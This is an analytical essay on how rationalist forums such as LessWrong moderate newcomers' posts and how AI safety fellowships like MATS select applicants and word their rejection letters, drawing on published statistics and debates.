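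Some years ago a researcher complained publicly about this arrangement after he filled in what looked like a membership application and heard nothing. The head of LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, explained that the team didn't answer those forms, and that membership was more like being a journal's editor than one of its authors. He told the researcher directly that the team had considered his record and decided that he fell short. Habryka praised one of the researcher's posts and said that more highly relevant papers or very strong references would change the decision. He added that the team might have a blind spot about the researcher's area.

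The exchange shows both the silence the researcher met and the explained rejection he could have had instead. He thanked Habryka for the information but still found the process passive, "a waiting-and-hoping game". He also thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Alignment Forum. Habryka said authors could ask about promotion if nothing had happened after a day. He said he got only one or two such requests a month and could have handled ten times as many, so the problem may have been that few people knew they could ask.

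Habryka also said the forum didn't give reasons for everything it declined to promote because he thought that would take two or three people working full-time. He had considered trial memberships but rejected them because he believed people hate having things taken away. That belief was a guess, based partly on his own disappointment after internships that he had known were unlikely to lead to jobs.

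### Which mistakes to make

LessWrong's moderators accept that they will sometimes refuse good posts. In 2023 they explained that because a moderator's judgement is imperfect, a stricter standard keeps out more good posts as well as more poor ones. How strict to be depends on how many poor posts are arriving.

An invented example illustrates the argument. A forum gets 20 good first posts every month, plus 20 poor ones in a quiet month or 200 in a busy one. A lenient moderator rejects 50% of the poor posts and 5% of the good ones, while a strict moderator rejects 90% of the poor posts and 30% of the good ones.

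| | Good posts admitted | Poor posts admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet month, lenient | 19 | 10 |
| Quiet month, strict | 14 | 2 |
| Busy month, lenient | 19 | 100 |
| Busy month, strict | 14 | 20 |

A lenient standard works well enough in the quiet month. In the busy month it leaves readers with five poor posts for every good one, and they may stop reading. A strict standard prevents that but rejects five more good authors. A good newcomer's chance of acceptance falls from 95% to 70% because of what other people submitted.

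The moderators' argument about posts is sound, but it leaves out what the authors do next. If the five good authors fix their introductions and come back, strictness does little harm. If they give up, the forum loses five capable people a month. There are hardly any figures on how authors respond to refusal. Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum seems to have published what share of first posts it refuses or how many refused authors try again.

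Critics, including the Alignment Forum researcher, say that outsiders can't tell what the standard is. The researcher asked for acceptance rates or examples of successful records. When LessWrong's team asked for comments on *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*, one reader said the draft came across as instructions on how to "audition for a spot in our prestigious club", and pointed out that newcomers are judging the site too. The draft strongly encouraged newcomers to read Yudkowsky's founding essays (about 700 posts), or at least a selection of 50. Other readers asked for examples of good and bad posts.

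The moderators now send every new user a guide that warns them about the site's standards. But the draft's author saw that this might not help much, because the newcomers who least need to worry about the standards are the most likely to worry, while those who most need the advice are likely to ignore it. If so, a sterner guide would put off careful people without deterring careless ones, which is the opposite of what defenders of strict filtering want.

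### A public list of refusals

LessWrong publishes the posts and comments that it refuses, usually with the reason. The moderators wanted people to be able to check their judgement, since they would be making more decisions out of readers' sight. They hoped that some readers would search the list for good work refused by mistake. They also thought the list would reassure newcomers, who could see how poor most refused posts were. They argued that a refusal would hurt less than having a published post voted down by many people.

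The list of rejected posts seems to have had some of the expected effects. One reader found the posts painful to read and respected the moderators more afterward. The new member who wrote *A Letter to the Editor* used the list as a guide to the rules. Another newcomer, whose first posts had been downvoted, told the moderators that a clear rejection would have been better, provided nobody could also downvote the rejected post. These are only three people, and all of them stayed long enough to comment, so their views may differ from those of people who left.

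The evidence from machine-learning conferences is less encouraging. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* reports that 28.4% of authors sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected papers. That figure may be too low, because the survey went to people involved in ICLR 2025, which publishes rejected papers, and so would have missed researchers who avoid such conferences altogether. Only 27.1% of all respondents supported publishing rejected papers, though over 80% supported publishing the reviews of accepted ones.

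The main worry in the survey, bias against resubmitted papers, matters less on a forum. Authors also disliked the idea of unfair criticism staying attached to their work for ever, and some feared for their reputation early in a career. Both worries are more relevant to a forum than that bias. Some authors also held back papers they didn't think were finished. Respondents disagreed about whether that was good. It saves reviewers' time, but it also stops people from submitting rough work to get feedback, and getting feedback is one of the main reasons for a newcomer to post on a forum.

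A LessWrong user can post under a pseudonym, which conference authors can't do once their papers are public. But someone posting to impress a fellowship needs their own name on the work, so they are the most exposed if the moderators refuse it. Refusals can draw public scrutiny, as they did under the announcement of the list, where readers argued at length about one refused comment and its author's motives.

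LessWrong could avoid much of this by leaving usernames off the list. Readers checking the moderators' judgement need the post and the reason for rejecting it, but seldom the author's name. The moderators acknowledged in 2023 that transparency meant embarrassing people, and said they had no good solution.

The list may also put off people the moderators are glad to lose. Of the 648 people who answered a question about this in the conference survey, about 45% preferred to deter very poor and AI-generated papers even if that also deterred some legitimate ones, and 38% preferred the reverse. Conferences and forums both have to read whatever arrives, and the case for deterrence gets stronger as AI makes submissions easier to produce.

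### The 2025 ban

Newcomers who get past the moderators may still receive blunt comments. LessWrong's longest argument about blunt commenting concerned Said Achmiz, a long-standing user known for short, sceptical questions such as "Examples?" Habryka (2025) announced a three-year ban on Achmiz in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. Habryka writes that he had spent about a hundred hours a year on the problem in almost every one of the previous seven years. Moderators had earlier warned Achmiz and, in 2023, limited him to three comments per post per week for three months.

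Habryka values harsh criticism of bad ideas and thinks Achmiz helped protect LessWrong from empty mutual praise, but he objects to how the exchanges went. Achmiz would ask a question or point out a gap, the author would write a long answer, and Achmiz would find it insufficient. This would continue until the author gave up and probably never posted again. Habryka guesses that answering a criticism well takes about five times as long as writing it, so a persistent critic can exhaust any author, however good the post. Authors also found the questions hard to ignore, because readers might take silence as an admission of ignorance.

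The dispute over Achmiz's bluntness includes a complaint that he didn't state his judgements. Under an essay on teaching by Benjamin Hoffman, he quoted some passages and added only "Hm." *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, a 2026 defence by a friend of his, explains that he was objecting to the use of fantasy stories as a model for teaching real skills. The objection is reasonable, and Achmiz explained it when asked. But "Skills in adventure stories are invented, so they tell us little about teaching" would have been blunter and much easier to answer.

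Habryka argues that veiled attacks deserve heavier penalties than open ones because they are harder to prove. The argument, which comes from economics, is that a penalty deters people only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what they gain. If moderators can prove one case in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. This only works if the moderators are right about which comments are veiled attacks, and Achmiz disputed that they were.

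Achmiz replied that he and the moderators disagreed about how a forum should work. He denied that his questions burdened authors unnecessarily, and challenged readers to check every time he had asked for examples and count how often the author could easily supply them. If authors usually couldn't, the questions were exposing a real weakness. Nobody seems to have done the count. He also suggested gentler remedies, such as a way for users to ignore each other.

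A friend of Achmiz describes how Achmiz improved one of the friend's posts by objecting to an analogy until the friend removed it, which made the post duller and clearer. The friend argues that honest authors should welcome such questions, since they learn something whenever one exposes a flaw and can downvote the rest.

The two sides argued most about whether Achmiz had driven authors away. Habryka wrote that many top authors gave Achmiz as a main reason for not posting. When Achmiz said nobody had produced even one real case, Habryka cited Duncan Sabien, a prolific author who had written that he kept an essay off LessWrong specifically because of Achmiz. Another moderator had recalled seven complaints in 2023 from users with at least 2,000 karma, one of whom had left the site and three or four of whom took part less. According to *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* (2023),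 Sabien and Achmiz were probably both among the five users who attracted the most complaints.

The evidence for other cases was weaker. Habryka had named the writer Scott Alexander among the discouraged authors, but Alexander told a friend of Achmiz, "I can't remember having any personal experience" of Achmiz. Alexander later said he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had. Jacob Falkovich, whom Habryka also named, had written in 2018 that his view of Achmiz had changed from negative to positive.

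Habryka says he would have made the same decision even if no prominent authors had complained, because he had read enough of the threads himself. The friend makes the good point that if the comments drove authors away, there should be complaints, so a shortage of solid ones counts against Habryka's account.

Falkovich found Achmiz disagreeable and took his criticism as a sign that Achmiz hated him or his work. He stopped reading it that way when Achmiz said that he was disagreeable on purpose. Regular users can learn this about a harsh critic, but a newcomer who reads "Examples?" under a first post has no way to know that everyone gets the same comment.

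Neither side's evidence covers newcomers. The seven complaints came from established users, and a newcomer who left after one bad exchange would probably not have written to the moderators. The friend's preferred remedy is for authors to bar a commenter from their own posts, as eight had done with Achmiz. This doesn't help newcomers either, because authors need 50 karma to do it on their personal blog posts and 2,000 to do it on front-page posts.

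Researchers should be able to measure the effect on newcomers, since the comments are public. They could take first posts with similar scores and compare retention between the newcomers Achmiz questioned and those he didn't. A gap wouldn't prove that his questions drove people away, because he may have picked the weaker posts, but finding no gap would count against Habryka's account. Comparing newcomers before and after the ban would be harder, because LessWrong changed its rules on AI text in the same period.

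The ban also had drawbacks. In a comment on Habryka's announcement, one supporter of Achmiz called the ban "a critical step backwards for this site" and wrote that this would be their last disagreement with the moderators, which sounds like a farewell. Vaniver, whose argument the supporter had criticised, replied in 2026 with a line of Yudkowsky's to the effect that good conduct doesn't excuse getting the wrong answer. By that standard, the better policy is the one that keeps more good authors, but nobody has counted how many each one keeps.

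### Whether the Stack Overflow result carries over

LessWrong's refusal notices look a lot like the rewritten notices that brought more refused newcomers back to Stack Overflow, so they probably keep more newcomers than vague refusals would.

The effect may well be smaller, though. Someone with a programming problem still needs an answer after the site closes their question, and can often fix the question in a few minutes. The author of a rejected essay can put it on a personal blog. Stack Overflow also sent edited questions to a queue for reopening, while LessWrong's announcement describes ways to appeal but no similar queue for revised posts.

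The reasons for rejection also differ. A notice about an unclear introduction could encourage an author who had feared that the idea was the problem. A notice about beginner-level content suggests that the next attempt will probably fail too, unless the author does a lot of reading first. That could be the right message for some people, but it is unlikely to bring them back.

LessWrong's moderators might not welcome even a large rise in retention. They raised their standard because the site was getting too many weak posts, so it would benefit only if the newcomers who came back wrote better ones, and those who came back to Stack Overflow didn't. Personal notes are the part of LessWrong's system most likely to improve returning newcomers' posts, but they also take moderators the most time.

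## Selecting fellows and writing to those turned down

Unlike a forum, which has room for every good first post, a fellowship has a fixed number of places and must reject some capable people. Revising also helps its applicants less. Someone who posts a weak introduction can fix it and post again within a week, while a rejected applicant usually waits months for the next round and may then lose to someone new. What a program should write to rejected applicants depends on how much its decision reveals about them. Most AI safety programs publish nothing that helps answer this, but there is a good deal of data on MATS.

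### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS (2026) is a set of 31 analyses covering five rounds of applications. It names no author, but it is presumably MATS's own work, since it draws on internal records and recommends changes to the next round. A note about "project memory" suggests that an AI agent did much of it. Some of the summaries disagree with the tables beside them, so the figures here come from the tables. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, for example, the share of applicants at bachelor's level grows in the text but falls from 44% to 35% in the table.

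These are MATS's numbers for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to an interview or test, or ranked | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

At the first stage, a language model screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. At the second, a language model scored the rest against a marking scheme. For experimental research, 50% of the score was for research skills, 35% for technical skills and 15% for soft skills such as communication. About 600 people advanced on their scores, and others advanced by special routes. The finalists then applied to particular mentors or teams of mentors, which MATS calls streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. The 63 ranked people who got no offer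 went on a waiting list.

Of the 2,077 people without an offer, 1,399 (two-thirds) were rejected in the two stages that relied on a language model's judgement. Wattal, who co-wrote the Stack Overflow study, expected people to react differently to a refusal from a machine, and MATS is now sending many refusals that are close to that. Another 615 people reached the last stage, but no stream ranked them. Of those, 285 never had an interview or test.

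The finalists had done a lot of work by then. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), by someone who won a place for autumn 2026, puts the whole application at 35 to 40 hours, more than half of it spent on 14 written answers for nine streams. The writer thinks 24 hours would have been enough, about 18 of them before any interview. If the 615 unranked finalists in the summer spent 18 hours each, the total was about 11,000 hours.

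### What a refusal says about ability

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one round (57 fellows), 34% in the next (67 fellows) and 26% in the one after that (55 fellows). The summary gives the figure as under 25%, but only the first of these rounds was below that.

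All three shares are probably too high, because a statistical model with many measures and few people fits some of the noise. This one seems to have used about five measures for the first round and nine for the other two. On average, nine columns of random numbers would "explain" about 14% of the variation among 67 people and 17% among 55. Five would explain about 9% among 57, slightly more than the real measures did in the first round.

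But only people MATS admitted have ratings, which makes applications look less informative than they are. Suppose that a score explains 36% of the variation in ability among all applicants, and that scores and ability both follow a bell curve. If a program admits the top 6% by score, the people admitted will have similar scores, so among them the score would explain only about 8% of the variation in ability. MATS's lowest figure could therefore come from a process that sorts the whole pool fairly well.

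The ratings also have faults. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but MATS found that the four ratings mostly reflect a single overall impression. Mentors presumably also differ in how generously they rate, and no application could predict that part of a rating.

MATS also looked at CodeSignal's standard coding test. A randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one between 70% and 78% of the time, depending on the round. Among fellows, though, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. MATS recommends giving the test little or no weight, but this result is weaker evidence against the test than it seems. Fellows admitted despite low scores probably had other strengths that impressed the selectors, and those strengths could make up for their weaker coding.

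MATS thinks it can hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ordering applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Similarly, the committees in the NeurIPS experiments agreed mainly on what to reject. The evidence about the bottom of the MATS pool is indirect, though. Streams hardly ever ranked the lowest-scoring finalists, so mentors agreed with the scores, but we can't tell how those finalists would have done as fellows because none were admitted.

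Some people whom the scores would have excluded did well with mentors. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 14 people failed the second stage but were training with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process. Streams ranked eight of them (57%), mostly through that process. Streams also ranked five of another 14 people who advanced on their coding scores alone, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the ordinary way. These groups are tiny, and Nanda's trainees weren't a random sample of those rejected, but a low score clearly doesn't rule out doing well with mentors.

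Yale's effective altruism group has similar data from a less technical program, an introductory discussion fellowship for students. The organisers had noticed that some people who barely got in became very active. They ranked fellows from four rounds in 2019 and 2020 by later involvement, from becoming the group's president down to dropping out, and compared that ranking with their interview scores. The correlations for the four rounds were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

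At most 17 fellows were ranked at a time, so a useful relationship could have gone unnoticed. In every round, the data were also compatible with a correlation of about 0.5. The Yale organisers admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring rounds, so the restricted range matters less there than at MATS. But their outcome was enthusiasm for a student group, which is no guide to research ability.

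The organisers therefore planned to accept everyone above a basic standard and to promise a later place to anyone they had no room for. Several people had taken up such promises before. Yale could do this because it had recruited more discussion leaders, but MATS depends on senior researchers who volunteer as mentors, and it can't easily find more of them.

A refusal from a program like MATS is therefore weak evidence about the ability of a finalist who just misses. The autumn applicant scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, apparently near the bottom. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant, as did two other fellowships, Astra and OpenAI's, but the ninth stream, OpenAI's safety team, said yes. People who fail everywhere are less likely to write about it, so we can't tell from one such story how often persistence succeeds. But Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has written that many of the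 people it rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants when he wrote that. It now accepts under 6%, so it must be rejecting more such people.

### People who apply again

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares the 567 summer 2026 applicants who had applied before with the 1,633 first-timers. Streams ranked 15.2% of the returning applicants and 6.2% of the first-timers. Among people who reached the last stage, they ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers.

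MATS's table suggests that returning applicants gain at least as much of their advantage at the last stage as at the earlier ones, although MATS concludes that most of it comes from clearing the earlier stages. About 49% of returning applicants reached the last stage, against 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Once there, they were 1.8 times as likely to end up on a stream's list. The last-stage figures need some caution. They are meant to cover only applicants for experimental research, but they include 791 people, while MATS counts 638 such finalists elsewhere. Correcting this would probably raise both groups' success rates at the last stage and leave the gap between them.

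A selection effect could produce all of the difference in these numbers, as it may have among the NIH near misses who applied again, so the difference doesn't show that a rejection does people good. People who came close last time are probably the most likely to try again, especially if the program told them they came close.

Returning applicants have also had more time to publish or take courses, and they know the form. Any of these could improve their results even if the rejection itself didn't help. The MATS form asks only whether people have applied before, not in which round or how far they got. MATS can probably find this out from its own records, which already link each person's application to later ratings.

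MATS could use the same records to calculate its retention rate, which it hasn't published. Its four previous rounds drew 4,812 completed applications, about eight and a half for every returning applicant in summer 2026. That ratio isn't a retention rate, because some people applied several times, others got in and had no reason to reapply, and some will return in a later round.

There is even less information about those who never return. Yale's organisers rejected perhaps 75 of the people they interviewed over five rounds. They knew of about three who had taken any part in the group afterwards, all of whom had reapplied and got in. *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, describes a student who spent more than two hours applying to a university's introductory AI safety fellowship, lost interest after being rejected, and went to work on ordinary machine learning. That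 student might have drifted away even after doing the fellowship. Still, an introductory course may be the worst place to be selective, since its applicants have the weakest ties to the field and the least evidence that they could contribute to it.

### What programs write

In 2026 a rejected applicant collected and compared letters from 26 organisations in and around AI safety. Almost all the programs encouraged people to apply again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot's courses, and many advised applicants to publish some work, for example on a blog or GitHub. A few sent only two or three sentences with no advice.

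Several programs do much more:

- MATS writes different letters for different stages. One person who reached the last stage got long comments on their work test and a reading list for their project, much of it written by a language model.
- Constellation, the research centre in Berkeley that runs Astra, explains what successful applicants had done that stood out, and gives separate advice by experience and field.
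- MARS, a mentored research program in Cambridge, wrote again about a month later with more information and encouragement.
- Lateral Workshop tells its strongest rejected applicants that they were among the strongest.
- Horizon, which places people in US policy jobs, invites its best rejected applicants to a paid-for workshop in Washington.
- ML4Good, which runs short introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter.

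ML4Good varies its form letter according to the reason for the decision. The organization suggests that overqualified people apply to teach, puts people who narrowly missed a place on a waiting list, and directs people who chose the wrong subject to the right one. Staff write each version only once, but it still tells people something true about their own case. Stack Overflow's rewritten notices worked in the same way.

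ML4Good may also find it easier than MATS to give a reason, because it can sometimes admit everyone who meets a set standard. Linsefors (2023), who has chosen people for events and for AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, explains the difference in *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback*. With a fixed bar, the selector has to decide why each rejected person falls short, so writing the reason down takes little extra work. When many applicants compete for a few places, the selector stops after finding enough good people. Most of the others just didn't stand out, and doubts about the rest may be vague impressions that another selector wouldn't share. Linsefors recommends telling these applicants how competitive the round was and what it took to get in.

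When the European Network for AI Safety was hiring a director, it couldn't comment on each application, so it told everyone it rejected early what the strongest candidates had in common and listed the usual reasons for turning people down. Several candidates said they were grateful. But applicants still have to work out which reasons apply to them, and someone who lacks confidence may decide that all of them do.

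### Encouragement that may not be true

Rejection letters often say that the program was impressed by the application. One researcher, who got several such letters before receiving an offer from MATS, found them hollow. The researcher suggested that programs say this only to applicants for whom they would write a reference that describes their strengths and weaknesses and that other fellowships could use. That would make the praise believable, because the program would be risking some of its reputation on it.

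"Please apply again" doesn't suit every rejected applicant. It is good advice for a near miss, but someone who scored in the bottom tenth may spend another 20 hours applying with almost no chance, and it distracts someone in the wrong field. Recommending an introductory course to a person who has already taken it is worse than saying nothing, because it suggests that nobody read the application. In one published template for people who need a lot more training, the program writes that it has had to turn away people it would gladly have worked with, and that the decision is no judgement on their potential. Those statements may be true of near misses, who get a different template.

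The Indian staffing company's "closer matches" message raised the same problem, but false hope does more harm here. Waiting is also a greater sacrifice in this field than in most. Kidd points out that the best option for many rejected applicants is a doctorate or an ordinary technology job, which is hard to accept for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years.

### Passing people on to other programs

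*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and suggests four low-effort ways to lose fewer good people. Programs could list similar programs with open applications in their rejection emails, and tell applicants who met the standard that they were turned down for lack of room. They could also let applicants who narrowly missed a place at one program skip the first round at another, and share a database of promising applicants who agree to be listed.

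The list of open programs is the easiest to defend. It takes one person about an hour per round, and similar programs often want different things, so a poor match for MATS may suit Astra. Letting people skip a round would also save applicants time, but the receiving program would have to trust the other's scores, which are noisy, as MATS's data show.

A shared database could also reduce a capable person's chance of getting into any program. Suppose someone has a 20% chance at each of three programs. If the programs decide independently, the chance of getting into at least one is 49%. If all three rely on the same first judgement, it is only 20%. The field is better off when its selectors make different mistakes, much as Cortes and Lawrence argued about reviewers. Programs could keep most of the database's benefit by sharing only favourable judgements, such as a list of near misses. This would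 give people extra chances without harming those whom the first program had wrongly judged to be long shots. It would also make it easier to comply with data-protection law, since people are more likely to agree to be on a list of near misses.

AIM trains people to start charities. In a discussion under *Why doesn't AIM maintain a near-miss founder pool*, its former chief executive wrote that AIM had tried a couple of times to help near misses start charities outside the program, but the charities weren't especially strong. The former chief executive estimated that filling new rounds partly from old finalists, without open applications, would save about 90% of the staff time spent on vetting and communication but lose about half of the talent. Jobs at existing charities and training for related careers had worked. These are one person's estimates, and founding a charity is harder than joining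 a research project. Still, they suggest that a program does more for near misses by helping them into an existing role than by offering a reduced version of what they missed.

### Staff time, legal risk and wrong reasons

Spending five minutes on each of the 2,077 people without an offer would take about 173 hours, or more than four weeks of one person's work. Spending ten minutes on each of the 615 unranked finalists would take about 103 hours. Kidd calls tailored advice for rejected applicants "really expensive", though he likes the idea of publishing application statistics.

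Whether 173 hours is a lot depends on how long selection takes. Hiring managers in AI safety first spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews with organisations and with experienced people trying to join the field. At that speed, a five-minute note would at least double the time spent on this first review, and the selector would have barely read the application. A ten-minute note to a finalist is easier to justify, because it takes about 1% of the time the finalist probably spent applying. If the roughly 100 MATS mentors divided the finalists among them, each would write about six notes, which would take an hour. Someone would have to coordinate this, because most finalists apply to several streams and could otherwise receive several notes.

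Versions like ML4Good's take far less staff time. If staff spend three hours writing each of seven letters and 20 seconds choosing one for each person, they spend about 33 hours in the first round and 12 hours in later ones.

Selectors also worry that an applicant could use a stated reason as evidence of unlawful discrimination. A comment under Linsefors's post recommends writing "You didn't demonstrate", followed by the missing skill, because this describes what the selector saw and makes no claim about the person. It's also good advice because the wording is blunt but leaves open the possibility that the applicant has the skill and failed to show it. Lawyers could approve a dozen such sentences once for selectors to reuse. The wording doesn't help when the real reason is a vague feeling about someone, but a program that can't put its reason into words should probably worry about its selection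 process as well as its letter.

Reasons for rejection can easily be too cautious to be useful. Seven interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* named feedback as one of the field's biggest opportunities to improve. Some had received comments so careful that they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described it badly or had applied at the wrong time. But detailed criteria would also help people who fake their applications. Recruiters already see CVs that match the job description too closely to be real, from candidates who can't discuss them in an interview.

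A rejection letter can give clear reasons that are wrong. MATS scores applicants separately on research, software engineering, machine-learning engineering, mathematics and soft skills, and software could easily put each person's weakest score in their letter. However, MATS found that the machine-learning engineering score did not help predict whether a stream would rank an applicant once the other scores were taken into account. A rejected applicant told to work on that skill might spend six months on it and be no closer to a place. A program that plans to give reasons should first check that those reasons matter to its mentors.

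Some people will argue with any reason they get, and selectors who have dealt with thousands of applicants complain that those who most need the feedback are the most likely to argue. The program can say in the letter that it won't discuss the decision further. An applicant who knows the reason and can't appeal is better off than one who isn't given a reason, even though the letter sounds cold.

### Choosing what to send

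Every program can tell every applicant its decision and how many people applied for how many places. Evidence from crowdsourcing suggests that even a bare refusal is better than silence, and the same numbers apply to every applicant. Sharing them should also make it easier for people to see the rejection as something other than a verdict on their ability, though nobody seems to have tested that.

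The near-miss letter has the best support after that. The Dutch near-losers applied less often for later grants and perhaps underrated their chances, and Howell's founders responded to learning how they ranked. Neither study tested a letter from a fellowship, so this is an inference. The letter works only if the program sends it to a small group that really came close. MATS could reasonably send it to the 63 people on its waiting list and to many of the 330 who got an interview or test but no ranking. It would be telling them that the order of people near the top is partly luck, which its own data support.

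Letters sorted by the reason for rejection come next, based on the evidence from Stack Overflow. They would probably lead more people to reapply, but that evidence gives no sign that the new applications would be better. A truthful letter to people far below the line may lead fewer of them to reapply. A program shouldn't count that as a failure if the letter suggests something they could realistically do next, such as a weekend hackathon, which would take much less time than another full application.

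The evidence for sending finalists individual notes is weak for the effort they take. The evidence that criticism improves work comes from mentors and examiners who saw the next draft, as MATS's mentors do with the fellows they admit, but a rejected finalist has no next draft to show them. The better argument for these notes is fairness to people who have given up 18 hours or more. Comments from a language model might supply the information with less effort, but they could be of little use if a reply helps mainly by showing that somebody read the work. A program that uses them should say so, and a mentor could add one sentence of their own.

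Following up with rejected applicants after a month takes little effort, but the evidence for it is only indirect. Inviting new Wikipedia editors to a help page for beginners kept more of them active, and an invitation to a particular event on a set date resembles that more than general encouragement does.

MATS could test most of this in a single round. It could send all 615 unranked finalists the standard letter for their stage and add a personal note for a random half. At ten minutes each, the notes would take about 51 hours to write. If 30% of those without a note applied again within a year, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 41% among those who received one. The next round's scores would show whether the notes had also improved the applications. MATS would also need to ask people whether they had applied elsewhere, since someone who joins Astra instead has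 not left the field.

Programs would have to start tracking the people they reject. None of the 17 AI safety talent programs examined in 2026 had published any follow-up of its rejected applicants, although all of them must have had the applicants' email addresses. ML4Good has since said that it aims to do this for its next round.
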